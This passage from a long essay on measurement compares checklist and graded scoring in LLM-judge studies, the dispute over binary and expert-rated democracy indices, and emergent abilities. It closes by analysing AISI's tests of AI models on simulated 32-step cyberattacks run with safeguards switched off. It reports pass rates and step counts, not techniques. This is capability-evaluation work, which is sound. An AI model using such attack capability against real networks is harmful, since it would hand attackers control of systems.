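Individual studies vary much more than these averages. In one, eight raters watched videos of 22 residents on an emergency-care course. Their intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people rated, was 0.30 for whether checklist steps were correct, 0.39 for whether they were timely, and 0.49 for the clinical part of a graded competency scale. But *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, a study of simulated emergencies with children, found reliability above 0.9 for both formats and credits careful design and rater training. The range from 0.30 to above 0.9 among checklists alone suggests that the choice of format matters less than the quality of the form and the rater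 training.

### LLM judges with yes-or-no criteria

The question has come up again because developers can now ask an LLM judge thousands of small questions at little cost. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) describes one such method, CheckEval, which breaks a broad quality such as fluency into yes-or-no questions and uses the share of yeses as the score. In HealthBench, which Cole also used, a judge likewise decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list written by physicians.

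*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites HealthBench to support the claim that binary scoring makes judgements on complex, subjective tasks more consistent, but its own results don't show this. Cai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge 800 chatbot replies to people in severe distress, and compared its scores with those of human experts. When GPT-4o gave one overall rating from 0 to 5, its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the experts'. When it answered five yes-or-no questions and added up the results, the correlation fell to 0.15. It rose to 0.48 only when they kept the five questions and added examples of experts reasoning through such cases step by step. The prompts differed in other ways too, so the format may not have caused the drop to 0.15. But the yes-or-no format wasn't enough to improve agreement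 with the experts, and the worked examples seem to have produced most of the improvement.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of yes-or-no criteria, 1,257 in all. It tests whether models can turn a packet of documents into a military planning brief, and an LLM judge marks the briefs against these criteria. To check the judge, four trained military planners independently marked the same 190 items. The judge's kappa with the majority of the planners was 0.54, while the planners' average kappa with one another was 0.43.

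Those two numbers aren't comparable, so they don't show that the judge is more reliable than the experts. A majority vote cancels out some of each planner's quirks, which makes it easier to agree with than a single planner. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had to drop 26 items on which the planners split two against two, and those were presumably among the hardest. Two of their other comparisons are fair. When they treated the judge as a fifth planner, its average kappa with the other four was 0.40. When they measured each planner against the majority of the other three, the average was 0.52, and the judge got 0.46 against the same majorities. So the judge is about as good as one more planner, and perhaps slightly worse.

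More notably, all these figures are low. Experts wrote each requirement to cover one claim that a marker could check in the brief, and they stated the conditions for passing and failing. Trained planners still reached only 0.43. The choice of judge also made a large difference. The LLM that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose scored 0.54 against the planners' majority, while two other LLMs scored 0.43 and 0.34 on the same items.

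Agreement was lowest on the 22 items describing serious mistakes that a brief should avoid, where the judge's kappa was 0.21. The planners found the mistake in 9% of cases and the judge found it in 45%. Skewed answers lower kappa here, as in the rare case above, but raw disagreement was also high, at 36% of the items. Judging by the markers' notes, the likely cause is that "pass" on these items meant the mistake was present, which led to errors by both people and the judge.

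Pass/fail scoring also doesn't correct for a judge that is too lenient. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts and seven LLM judges marked more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level mathematics on a six-level scale, with a pass mark of 0.9 out of 1. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The most lenient judge, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2%, including about three-quarters of those the experts failed. These figures imply that it agreed with the experts on about 74% of proofs, with a kappa of only about 0.28.

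Gonzalez and colleagues also tried prompts that allowed only pass or fail, in case the six levels had confused the judges. They found the same pattern of leniency but don't give figures. In some runs the judges also wrote critiques, which often identified a serious flaw in a proof that the judge then passed. The judges gave these flaws too little weight, and removing the middle grades doesn't correct that. All seven judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be stricter.

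A judge can also have an overall pass rate similar to the experts' and still disagree with them on many individual proofs. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate, 72.2%, was the closest to the experts'. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs they failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed, and these errors mostly cancelled out in the total.

### Fewer levels or narrower questions

When an evaluator replaces one broad rating with a checklist, at least three things change at once: each answer has fewer levels, each question is narrower, and there are more questions. Studies that report a gain from checklists often can't separate the effects of these changes.

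Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, ran one of the largest comparisons. Four open-weight models recommended drug treatment for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes, and the same four models then rated the recommendations. In one condition, the rater gave a direct score from 0 to 100 on each of seven questions, such as whether the treatment suited the patient's other illnesses. In the other, the rater received a list of elements that a good recommendation for that patient should contain and scored each one 0, 1 or 2. The researchers then converted the total to a score out of 100.

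The direct scores averaged between 74 and 78 on all seven questions, while the element scores were much more spread out, averaging between 27 and 66. Element scoring also better separated good recommendations from weaker ones. The gap between recommendations from models with access to reference documents and the rest was 1.8 to 5.1 times as wide as with direct scoring.

That is a substantial gain, but it can't come from yes-or-no scoring, because each element had three levels. We also can't attribute it to the format alone, because only the raters in the element condition knew what the right treatment for each patient should include. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of this information from that of the format. They also didn't have clinicians rate the same recommendations, so the wider gap may not match what a doctor would see.

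Element scoring did not make every rater more consistent. When Nemotron rated the same recommendation several times, the standard deviation of its scores rose from 5.7 points to 12.6, while Gemma-4's stayed at about 3. Nemotron's increase is less serious than it looks because the scores as a whole also spread out, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7, so its noise may have grown roughly in proportion to the differences it was meant to measure.

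*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, suggests more directly that asking judges narrower questions raises agreement. LLM judges first scored each answer on a few abstract qualities using a continuous scale, and the rank correlation between judges was 0.35. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the judges instead used a fixed checklist of five to eight specific criteria for each question, marking each criterion as met, partly met or not met. *OpenBioRQ* attributes the rise to the fixed criteria, because every judge now looked for the same things.

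Part of that rise could come simply from asking more questions, since errors in separate answers partly cancel. A standard formula in testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of $k$ judgements combined when each has reliability $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If the checklist doubled the number of judgements without improving any of them, a correlation of 0.35 would rise to about 0.52. That is well short of 0.82, so the new questions were probably better as well as more numerous. But the figures only measure agreement among LLM judges, who could still be wrong.

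Other researchers have kept the questions fixed and changed only the scale, and found small effects. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that LLM judges were modestly more reliable with five points than with three, but not consistently better with seven than with five. More detailed instructions tended to make their scores vary less when the prompt was reworded.

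Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The intraclass correlation between the students' average and the models' average was 0.85, 0.81 and 0.84 respectively. It varied far more by task. On the scale from 0 to 5, it was 0.91 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.52 for judging open-ended answers. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so they tested the range of numbers rather than the number of levels, and they didn't test a yes-or-no scale.

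Even the difference between tasks needs care, because the graded statistics have their own version of the rare-event problem. The intraclass correlation compares real variation between items with all the variation in the scores:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

If the items barely differ in quality, the numerator is small and so is the result, however closely the raters agree. On the open-ended answers, the typical gap between the models' average and the students' average was 8.5% of the scale's range. On the sentence pairs, the typical gap was larger, at 10.2%, even though the correlation was much higher.

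A judge can distinguish only so many levels. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), the study behind ELITR-Bench, a test of questions about meetings, compared GPT-4's scores out of 10 with human scores. The ten grades fell into only three groups that differed in quality: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. This is a good argument against using a ten-point scale with GPT-4, but it supports three levels rather than two.

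A middle grade can also record a rater's doubt. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well LLM judges assess AI agents' use of software tools, and lets the judges answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Converting these answers to yes or no produced a ranking of the judges that had almost no correlation with the original (0.03), and *AgentJudgeBench* recommends keeping the middle grade. The test was rather unfair to binary scoring, however, because the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, which rewarded the judges that hedged most. A judge that had to choose between yes and no would have got some of those cases wrong.

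On this evidence, most of the gain from checklists comes from telling raters exactly what to look for, and adding a third level does little harm to agreement and may improve it. But the evidence is indirect, because none of these studies gave the same raters broad and narrow questions about the same cases, in both yes-or-no and graded form, with equally detailed instructions throughout.

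## Bias in judged scores: the dispute over measuring democracy

Raters who agree closely with one another can still all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each of $n$ raters makes an error with two parts: a random part of their own, with variance $\sigma^2$, and a bias $b$ that all of them share. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first. Kappa can't reveal $b$ either, because it only compares raters with one another.

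Political scientists have argued for decades about how to measure democracy, and much of the argument is about bias in judged scores. Some use a yes-or-no measure based on observable facts, while others use graded scores based on expert judgement.

### A yes-or-no measure of democracy

Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues (1996), in *Classifying Political Regimes*, sorted 141 countries into democracies and dictatorships for each year from 1950, or from independence, to 1990. They define a democracy as a regime that fills its main offices through contested elections, in which the opposition has some chance of winning and can take office if it does. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, extended the data to 199 countries and to 2008. To count as a democracy, a country must pass four rules:

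1. Voters elect the chief executive, or elect the body that chooses the chief executive.
2. Voters elect the legislature.
3. More than one party competes.
4. An incumbent has lost power in an election under the same rules that brought that incumbent to office.

The fourth rule deals with ruling parties that keep winning. Such a party may be popular and willing to leave office if it loses, or it may hold elections only because it is sure to win, and outsiders can't tell which until it faces defeat. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 until it lost in 1993 and handed over power, so Cheibub and colleagues count Japan as a democracy for the whole period. Malaysia's ruling party failed to win a majority of votes in 1969, then closed parliament and rewrote the constitution, so they count Malaysia as a dictatorship from independence in 1957.

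In Botswana, neither had happened. One party had won every election since independence in 1966, with little visible repression and no apparent fraud. Alvarez and colleagues chose to count such countries as dictatorships, which means accepting some misses in order to avoid false alarms. They also flagged these cases so that other researchers could reclassify them. (Readers of both papers should note that Cheibub and colleagues use "Type II error" for a missed democracy, while Alvarez and colleagues use it for a false one.)

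This convention determines the classification of 389 of the 4,730 country-years in the original data, or about 8%. Counting them as democracies would raise the number of democratic country-years by 22%, from 1,740 to 2,129. In the extended data, the convention determines the classification of 11.9% of country-years, mostly because the new data include many former Soviet republics where incumbents always win.

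Alvarez and colleagues defend their choice with Bayes' rule. They estimate the chance that a country is a democracy when one party holds more than two-thirds of the seats:

$$P(\text{democracy} \mid \text{over two-thirds}) = \frac{0.126 \times 0.37}{0.38} \approx 0.12$$

However, the calculation is partly circular, because 0.37 is the share of country-years they classified as democratic after counting undefeated parties as dictatorships.

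### Is democracy a matter of degree?

In 1989 the political scientists Bollen and Jackman argued that democracy is always a matter of degree and that a dichotomy blurs differences between borderline cases. Alvarez and colleagues accept that some democracies are more democratic than others, but deny that every regime has some amount of democracy. They compare democracy to pregnancy, which can be more or less advanced, although nobody is half pregnant. In their view, a borderline case shows only that the rules for classifying regimes are bad or that information is missing.

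This is a good answer for Botswana, where observers didn't know what the ruling party would do if it lost. Uncertainty about which of two classes a country belongs to doesn't justify adding a third. But the answer is weaker for a country where the government harasses the opposition so much that it loses many votes, but not so much that it cannot win. An observer could know all the facts about such a country and still think its elections are only partly contested.

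Alvarez and colleagues also argue that a binary scale contains less error. They imagine seven countries, one at each level of a seven-point scale, and raters who make one-point errors with a probability of 0.2 and larger errors less often. The expected errors add up to about 3.5 points on the full scale. They calculate a total of about 2 points on a binary scale that replaces levels 1 to 4 with 2.5 and levels 5 to 7 with 5.5.

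This calculation counts only the countries on the wrong side of the cut-off. A country whose true level is 1 is also 1.5 points off when raters correctly place it in the lower group. Even if raters made no mistakes, these differences would add up to 6.5 points across the seven countries, so the binary scale does worse if democracy really has seven levels.

The binary scale would lose less information if countries clustered at the extremes, and Cheibub and colleagues say they do. Polity, a 21-point scale of political regimes, shows strong clustering, with 71% of cases in the top four or bottom four values. The evidence is much weaker on the 13-point scale from Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties. On that scale, 56% of cases are in the top three or bottom three values, but an even spread would put 46% there.

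They argue more convincingly that the easy cases make different measures look interchangeable. Polity and Freedom House correlate at 0.90 across all cases but only 0.67 without the extremes. Any reasonable measure will get Sweden and North Korea right, so a high overall correlation is little evidence of how well a measure scores harder cases such as Botswana.

Cheibub and colleagues also object that graded scores can be hard to interpret. Freedom House rates political rights from 0 to 4 in each of ten categories and adds up the ratings, so nearly ten million possible sets of ratings produce only 41 totals. Its score for China, a dictatorship, improved in 1978, but Cheibub and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to call one dictatorship more democratic than another.

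Elkins (2000) moved the argument from definitions to empirical tests. He found that a binary measure may miss a relationship between democracy and an outcome that a graded measure reveals. Cheibub and colleagues concede that this may be true, but object that he assumes democracy is continuous. They add that many theories are about whether a country is a democracy. The first objection seems hasty, because if differences within each class were only noise, graded scores should usually predict other outcomes worse than binary scores do.

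Collier and Adcock (1999) argue that the choice between a binary and a graded measure should depend on the purpose of the research. A dichotomy makes sense for studying transitions to democracy, because the researcher needs to date them. Researchers who study gradual erosion need degrees, since a binary measure can't show a democracy getting worse until it stops being one. This seems the most sensible position, because it doesn't require anyone to settle what democracy really is before measuring it.

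### How V-Dem combines expert ratings

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that produces graded scores with the help of thousands of experts. Five to ten experts typically answer each question for a given country and year. For example, they rate whether an election was free and fair on a five-point scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (yes).

Experts can see the same election in the same way and still give it different grades, because they draw the lines between grades in different places. V-Dem tries to correct for this with a statistical model. Let $z_{ct}$ be the true level of some quality in country $c$ in year $t$. Expert $r$ perceives that level with some random error, which has standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and gives a grade according to where the perceived level falls among that expert's own cut-offs, $\tau_{r,k}$. The probability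 that the expert gives grade $k$ or lower is

$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k} - z_{ct}}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of the normal curve below a given point. This is much like the model that Cole used for an LLM judge, but with several raters and several cut-offs.

The model estimates the countries' levels, the experts' cut-offs and the experts' reliability together. Experts whose ratings move differently from everyone else's get a larger $\sigma_r$ and therefore less weight. An expert with half as much random error gets roughly four times the weight. The resulting scores are on an interval scale only if the errors are normal, as assumed, because the model infers the distance between grades from how experts use them.

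If every expert rated only one country, a strict expert on a good country would look the same as a lenient expert on a bad one. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate several countries, which it calls bridging. It also asks experts to rate vignettes, short descriptions of invented countries. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same facts, so differences in their grades reveal differences in their cut-offs.

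Suppose five experts grade one of Botswana's elections 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. If the two who gave a 4 also grade the vignettes higher than the others do, the model treats them as lenient and infers that all five perceived the election similarly. If they are no more lenient than the others, their grades raise the estimate, and the disagreement makes it less certain. V-Dem publishes this uncertainty as a range around each score.

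V-Dem then combines many such scores into an Electoral Democracy Index from 0 to 1, with components for suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the index is the average of a sum and a product of these five components, so a country that does very badly on one can't fully make up for it on the others. Botswana can get a fairly high score without its ruling party ever losing.

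Experts disagreed about how democratic Botswana was. Most analysts considered its elections free and fair, according to Cheibub and colleagues, but Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, put it among 35 authoritarian regimes that held competitive elections in the early 1990s.

In October 2024 Botswana's ruling party finally lost an election and gave up power peacefully. Under the fourth rule, Botswana now counts as a democracy, including in earlier years back to the last change in its electoral rules. One election can reverse decades of binary scores, but it doesn't affect V-Dem's scores for those years. Alvarez and colleagues admit that the revised scores could be wrong, because a party that accepts defeat today might not have accepted it 30 years earlier.

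V-Dem's model can correct for one strict expert, but not for experts who all become stricter at the same time. Suppose every expert's cut-offs rise by $\delta$ in a given year. Then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{(\tau_{r,k}+\delta) - z_{ct}}{\sigma_r}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k} - (z_{ct}-\delta)}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

The grades will be the same as if the standards had stayed constant and every country had become less democratic by $\delta$. The model assumes that each expert's cut-offs are constant over time, so it will report a decline. Reliability weights could increase the error, because if most experts have become too harsh, the few who haven't will look unreliable.

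### Is democracy declining around the world?

In 2024 this possibility became the subject of a public dispute. V-Dem had reported that the democracy enjoyed by the average person in 2022 was back to its 1986 level. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, asked whether facts that need little judgement showed the same decline, and mostly found that they didn't:

- Incumbent parties had been losing elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, fallen.
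- An index of whether several parties could compete rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s and then stayed there.
- Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times. They tried to stay on in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend.
- The number of journalists in jail had risen since about 2000, but the number murdered had fallen since about 2008.

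Little and Meng averaged 12 such indicators into an index, which in 2020 was almost as high as it had ever been. The gap between this index and the expert scores was fairly modest when every country counted equally, because the expert scores had declined only slightly. Weighting countries by population made that decline larger and also produced a late fall in the index, though the fall depended heavily on India and China.

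Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic as news coverage of democratic decline increased. In their formal model, the change in the average expert score equals the real change plus the change in the experts' shared bias, so a constant bias would not distort the trend.

They also consider whether leaders have switched to subtler methods, which experts notice but simple indicators miss. They doubt that this explains the gap, because leaders who had become better at undermining democracy should be winning more elections. This objection is reasonable but not decisive, since an unpopular government might cheat just enough to keep winning as often as before.

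Knutsen and colleagues, who include V-Dem's director, replied by testing in several ways whether scorers had grown more pessimistic. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's index fell clearly in 32 countries, rose clearly in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100. There were also more declines in freedom of expression than in the conduct of elections. General pessimism should have lowered scores more evenly, though it might distort them most where the evidence is most ambiguous.

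Another of their tests is less convincing. V-Dem lets experts revise their earlier ratings, and on each question checked, fewer than 1.4% of experts had done so since 2019, with no systematic shift towards pessimism. But experts who left their old ratings alone and applied harsher standards to recent years would still produce the false decline that Little and Meng worry about.

Knutsen and colleagues are more convincing when they criticise Little and Meng's alternative index. On that index, China had a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Turkey got its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng had warned against using the index for individual countries, and errors that stay constant would not distort a global trend. However, missing data could distort it, and 43% of country-years lacked at least a quarter of the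 indicators. Gaps were more common where V-Dem recorded a decline. That pattern relies on the disputed V-Dem scores, but it is still a reason to distrust an average of whatever data are available.

For a later experiment, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. They asked roughly half the experts about the global trend first, to see whether thinking about it would make them gloomier about their own country. The scale ran from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase).

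| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | Global trend first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The effect was statistically significant for views of restaurants but not for views of democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their general mood out of their judgments about their own subject. They may be right, but the interval for democracy easily includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. The question was also a weak treatment, since most of the experts were already pessimistic.

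Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' views with the ratings those experts had given V-Dem. Among experts rating the same country, those most optimistic about the global trend recorded changes between 2012 and 2023 that were 0.09 higher than those recorded by the most pessimistic, where 1 is the full range of the grading scale. The researchers call this difference small and note that ratings were more strongly linked to experts' views of their own country.

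But the decline these experts recorded was small too, averaging 0.03 on the questions in V-Dem's liberal democracy index. Their views of the global trend averaged 0.18, where 0.5 is neutral. If the link between pessimism and lower ratings were entirely causal, neutral experts would have given ratings about $0.09 \times 0.32 \approx 0.03$ higher, which would have erased the average decline. This estimate probably overstates the effect of pessimism, because seeing democracy decline at home can make an expert gloomier about the world. But a bias that all the experts shared equally would not show up in a comparison between them.

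The most useful evidence on the size of the decline combines the two approaches. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict scores on existing democracy indices. They found that the average level of democracy had stayed flat or declined modestly, and that the decline began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested. Two of these researchers had also co-written the V-Dem reply, so the finding is a partial concession to Little and Meng. The estimate could still be too optimistic if leaders now do most of their damage in ways that observable facts don't capture.

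### Separating the rules from the number of levels

The binary measure of Alvarez and colleagues differs from V-Dem's index in having only two values and in relying on rules about observable events. Its main advantage is that other people can apply the rules and get the same result. This advantage comes from the rules, so a graded measure can have it too. Little and Meng's index, for example, is graded but also relies mostly on observable facts. Like the binary measure, it misses abuses that its indicators don't cover.

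Turning expert scores into yes or no wouldn't remove the experts' shared bias, and could make its effects look larger. If all experts became slightly harsher and every country's score fell by 0.03, the global average would fall by only 0.03, but every country less than 0.03 above the cut-off would change category. Counts of countries in decline have a similar problem. V-Dem counted 42 countries moving towards autocracy in 2023, up from 11 in 2003, according to Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?*. The rise may be real, but a count is more sensitive than an average to a small shift in standards.

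Rules don't guarantee accuracy either. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts a country as democratic if its name includes "democratic". Everyone who applied it would get the same wrong answer for North Korea. They call a measure observer-invariant if all observers get the same result from it, and point out that this removes random error but not bias. The fourth rule is a more serious example, because everyone who applied it to Botswana made the same choice and may have made the same mistake. But that choice was visible, with a known direction and a list of affected cases, so a researcher who disagreed could reverse it, whereas nobody can reverse a change in mood among hundreds of experts that way.

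Indicators that seem factual can also involve judgement. In one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, two people coding the same cases agreed between 58% and 98% of the time, depending on the question, and 83% on average. Even the four rules leave some room for disagreement, especially about how long a country's current institutions have existed.

For any index that tracks change, the bias that matters most is one that changes over time. This can happen in expert ratings when the experts' standards change, and in observable indicators when leaders learn to avoid the abuses that people count. Little and Meng suggest asking experts to collect facts where possible, such as the share of the media that the state owns. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected dates back to 1900, so that they judge the present against a longer history. An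 index could also have experts grade the same vignettes about invented countries every few years. Because the vignettes never change, a fall in their grades would mean that the experts' standards must have risen.

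## Scoring capability tests: whole tasks, steps and time horizons

A computer can often check whether a model has finished a task, so capability tests can avoid many of the disputes over expert ratings of democracy. But testers still have to decide whether to give credit only for finishing the whole task (all-or-nothing scoring) or also for steps completed along the way (partial credit).

Suppose an attack has 32 steps in a fixed order, a model has the same chance $p$ of completing each step, and one failure ends the run. The chance of finishing is $p^{32}$, and the average number of steps completed is

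$$p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32} = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

| Success rate per step | Runs that finish | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

When a model's success rate at each step rises from 80% to 90%, the average number of steps it completes more than doubles, but a tester who counts only finished runs will probably miss the improvement. Even at 90%, there is a 71% chance that none of ten runs will finish. As the rate rises from 90% to 98%, the model seems to learn suddenly how to carry out the attack, even though it has improved gradually at each step.

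### Do abilities appear suddenly?

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about how AI models gain abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability "emergent" if large models have it and small models don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. If dangerous abilities are emergent, they could appear without warning.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the models. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a digit. Suppose its chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with its number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers inside it):

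$$p(N) = \exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha < 0$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If an answer has $L$ tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is $p^L$, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$, which falls gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they required the whole answer to be right, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly as the models got larger. When they counted the errors in the same answers, the models improved gradually. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smaller models got whole answers right more often than chance would explain. Small tests can easily miss such rare successes, because a model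 that succeeds 0.1% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

Cut-offs produce jumps too. Multiple-choice tests usually give a model 1 if it assigns the highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise in the probability of the right one from 0.45 to 0.55 moves the score from 0 to 1. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed a jump under this rule, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth.

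BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, has 39 metrics and often applies several to the same task. At most five metrics showed signs of a jump, and more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of them, this multiple-choice rule and exact matching of the whole answer.

But changing the metric doesn't always make a jump disappear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and compared their scores on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Accuracy started to improve only after the loss fell below a certain value, and so did two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found simultaneous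 jumps in several continuous measures, such as word length, but its models were small.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Developers start training from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different results even with identical data. As model size increases, some models improve suddenly and others steadily. The chance that a model learns a skill rises smoothly with size, but the models cluster into those that have learned it and those that haven't. In that case a pass/fail score describes each model quite well, whereas the average across models describes none of them. Training a large model many times would cost too much, so the evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained larger ones, and it may not apply to the most advanced systems.

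*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass/fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. For dangerous abilities, the answer matters less than how much warning testers get. A victim cares whether the whole attack works, so a rise in the completion rate from 3% to 52% is a real increase in danger, even if the model improved smoothly at every step. But Schaeffer and colleagues give testers a good reason to score the steps as well, since doing so makes many jumps visible in advance. Finer scores won't help if the ability really does have a tipping point, and testers can't tell beforehand whether it does.

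Their remedy also works less well for attacks than for arithmetic. A model that gets one digit wrong still writes the others, but a model stuck at step 5 of an attack never reaches step 20. A tester could fix this by starting some runs with the earlier steps already done.

### AISI's cyber ranges

In AISI's results for The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack, an ability seems to appear suddenly while the underlying progress is gradual. Claude Opus 4.6 completed no runs and Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 in 10, but the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22.

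Ten attempts leave a lot of doubt about the true pass rate. The table gives 95% intervals for AISI's main results, calculated with Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Model | Simulated network | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
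| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

An interval from 11% to 60% covers very different levels of danger. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once at the bottom of the interval and a 99% chance at the top.

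The later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first, but that alone is weak evidence that it was better. If the two versions were equally able, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI had other evidence of improvement, because the later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Cooling Tower is a simulated industrial control system, and the first version had never passed it.

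AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, the hardest of these networks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure problem halted the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Leaving out the halted run is reasonable because the problem had nothing to do with the model. Counting it as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's pass rate from 100% to 92%.

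The pass counts differ enough to show that both Astra models are far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. They can't show which Astra model is better, and a still more capable model would get the same perfect score. The passes also apply only to the test conditions, in which AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

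Failures also depend on the conditions, especially on how many tokens a model may use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its experiments on these networks and thought that performance would probably keep improving with more. A failed run on The Last Ones therefore means only that the model didn't finish within its token budget. In The Decoder's account of AISI's results, older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early, while the newest ones kept improving steeply past a million tokens, so a small budget would have shown a smaller gap between them.

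### What partial credit is worth

Partial credit can separate models that all fail, but it counts every step equally even though some are harder. AISI's figures suggest how much the steps differ in difficulty. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished 30% of its runs, as Mythos Preview did, would have a success rate of 96.3% per step, and its failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed runs averaged about 18. The mismatch is greater for Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps but never finished a run. If the steps were equally hard, a model with that average should finish about one run in five.

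Both mismatches would make sense if the later steps are harder, but there are too few runs to be sure. If the later steps are harder, the advance from 16 steps to 22 may have been larger than an advance from 10 to 16 would have been.

A tester could weight the steps, but it isn't obvious how. The Decoder shows AISI grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones, the last of which is full control of the network. Suppose a model completes 16 steps that make up four milestones and would take an expert 4 of the 20 hours. It has completed 50% of the attack by steps, 44% by milestones and 20% by human time. All three figures are defensible, but none measures how close the model is to causing harm.

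Early steps, such as exploring a network, may do no harm if the model then gets stuck. Ten runs that each complete half of the attack have the same average as five complete attacks and five immediate failures, but only the complete attacks give anyone control of the network. The average number of steps completed can therefore mislead unless the tester also reports how many runs completed the attack.

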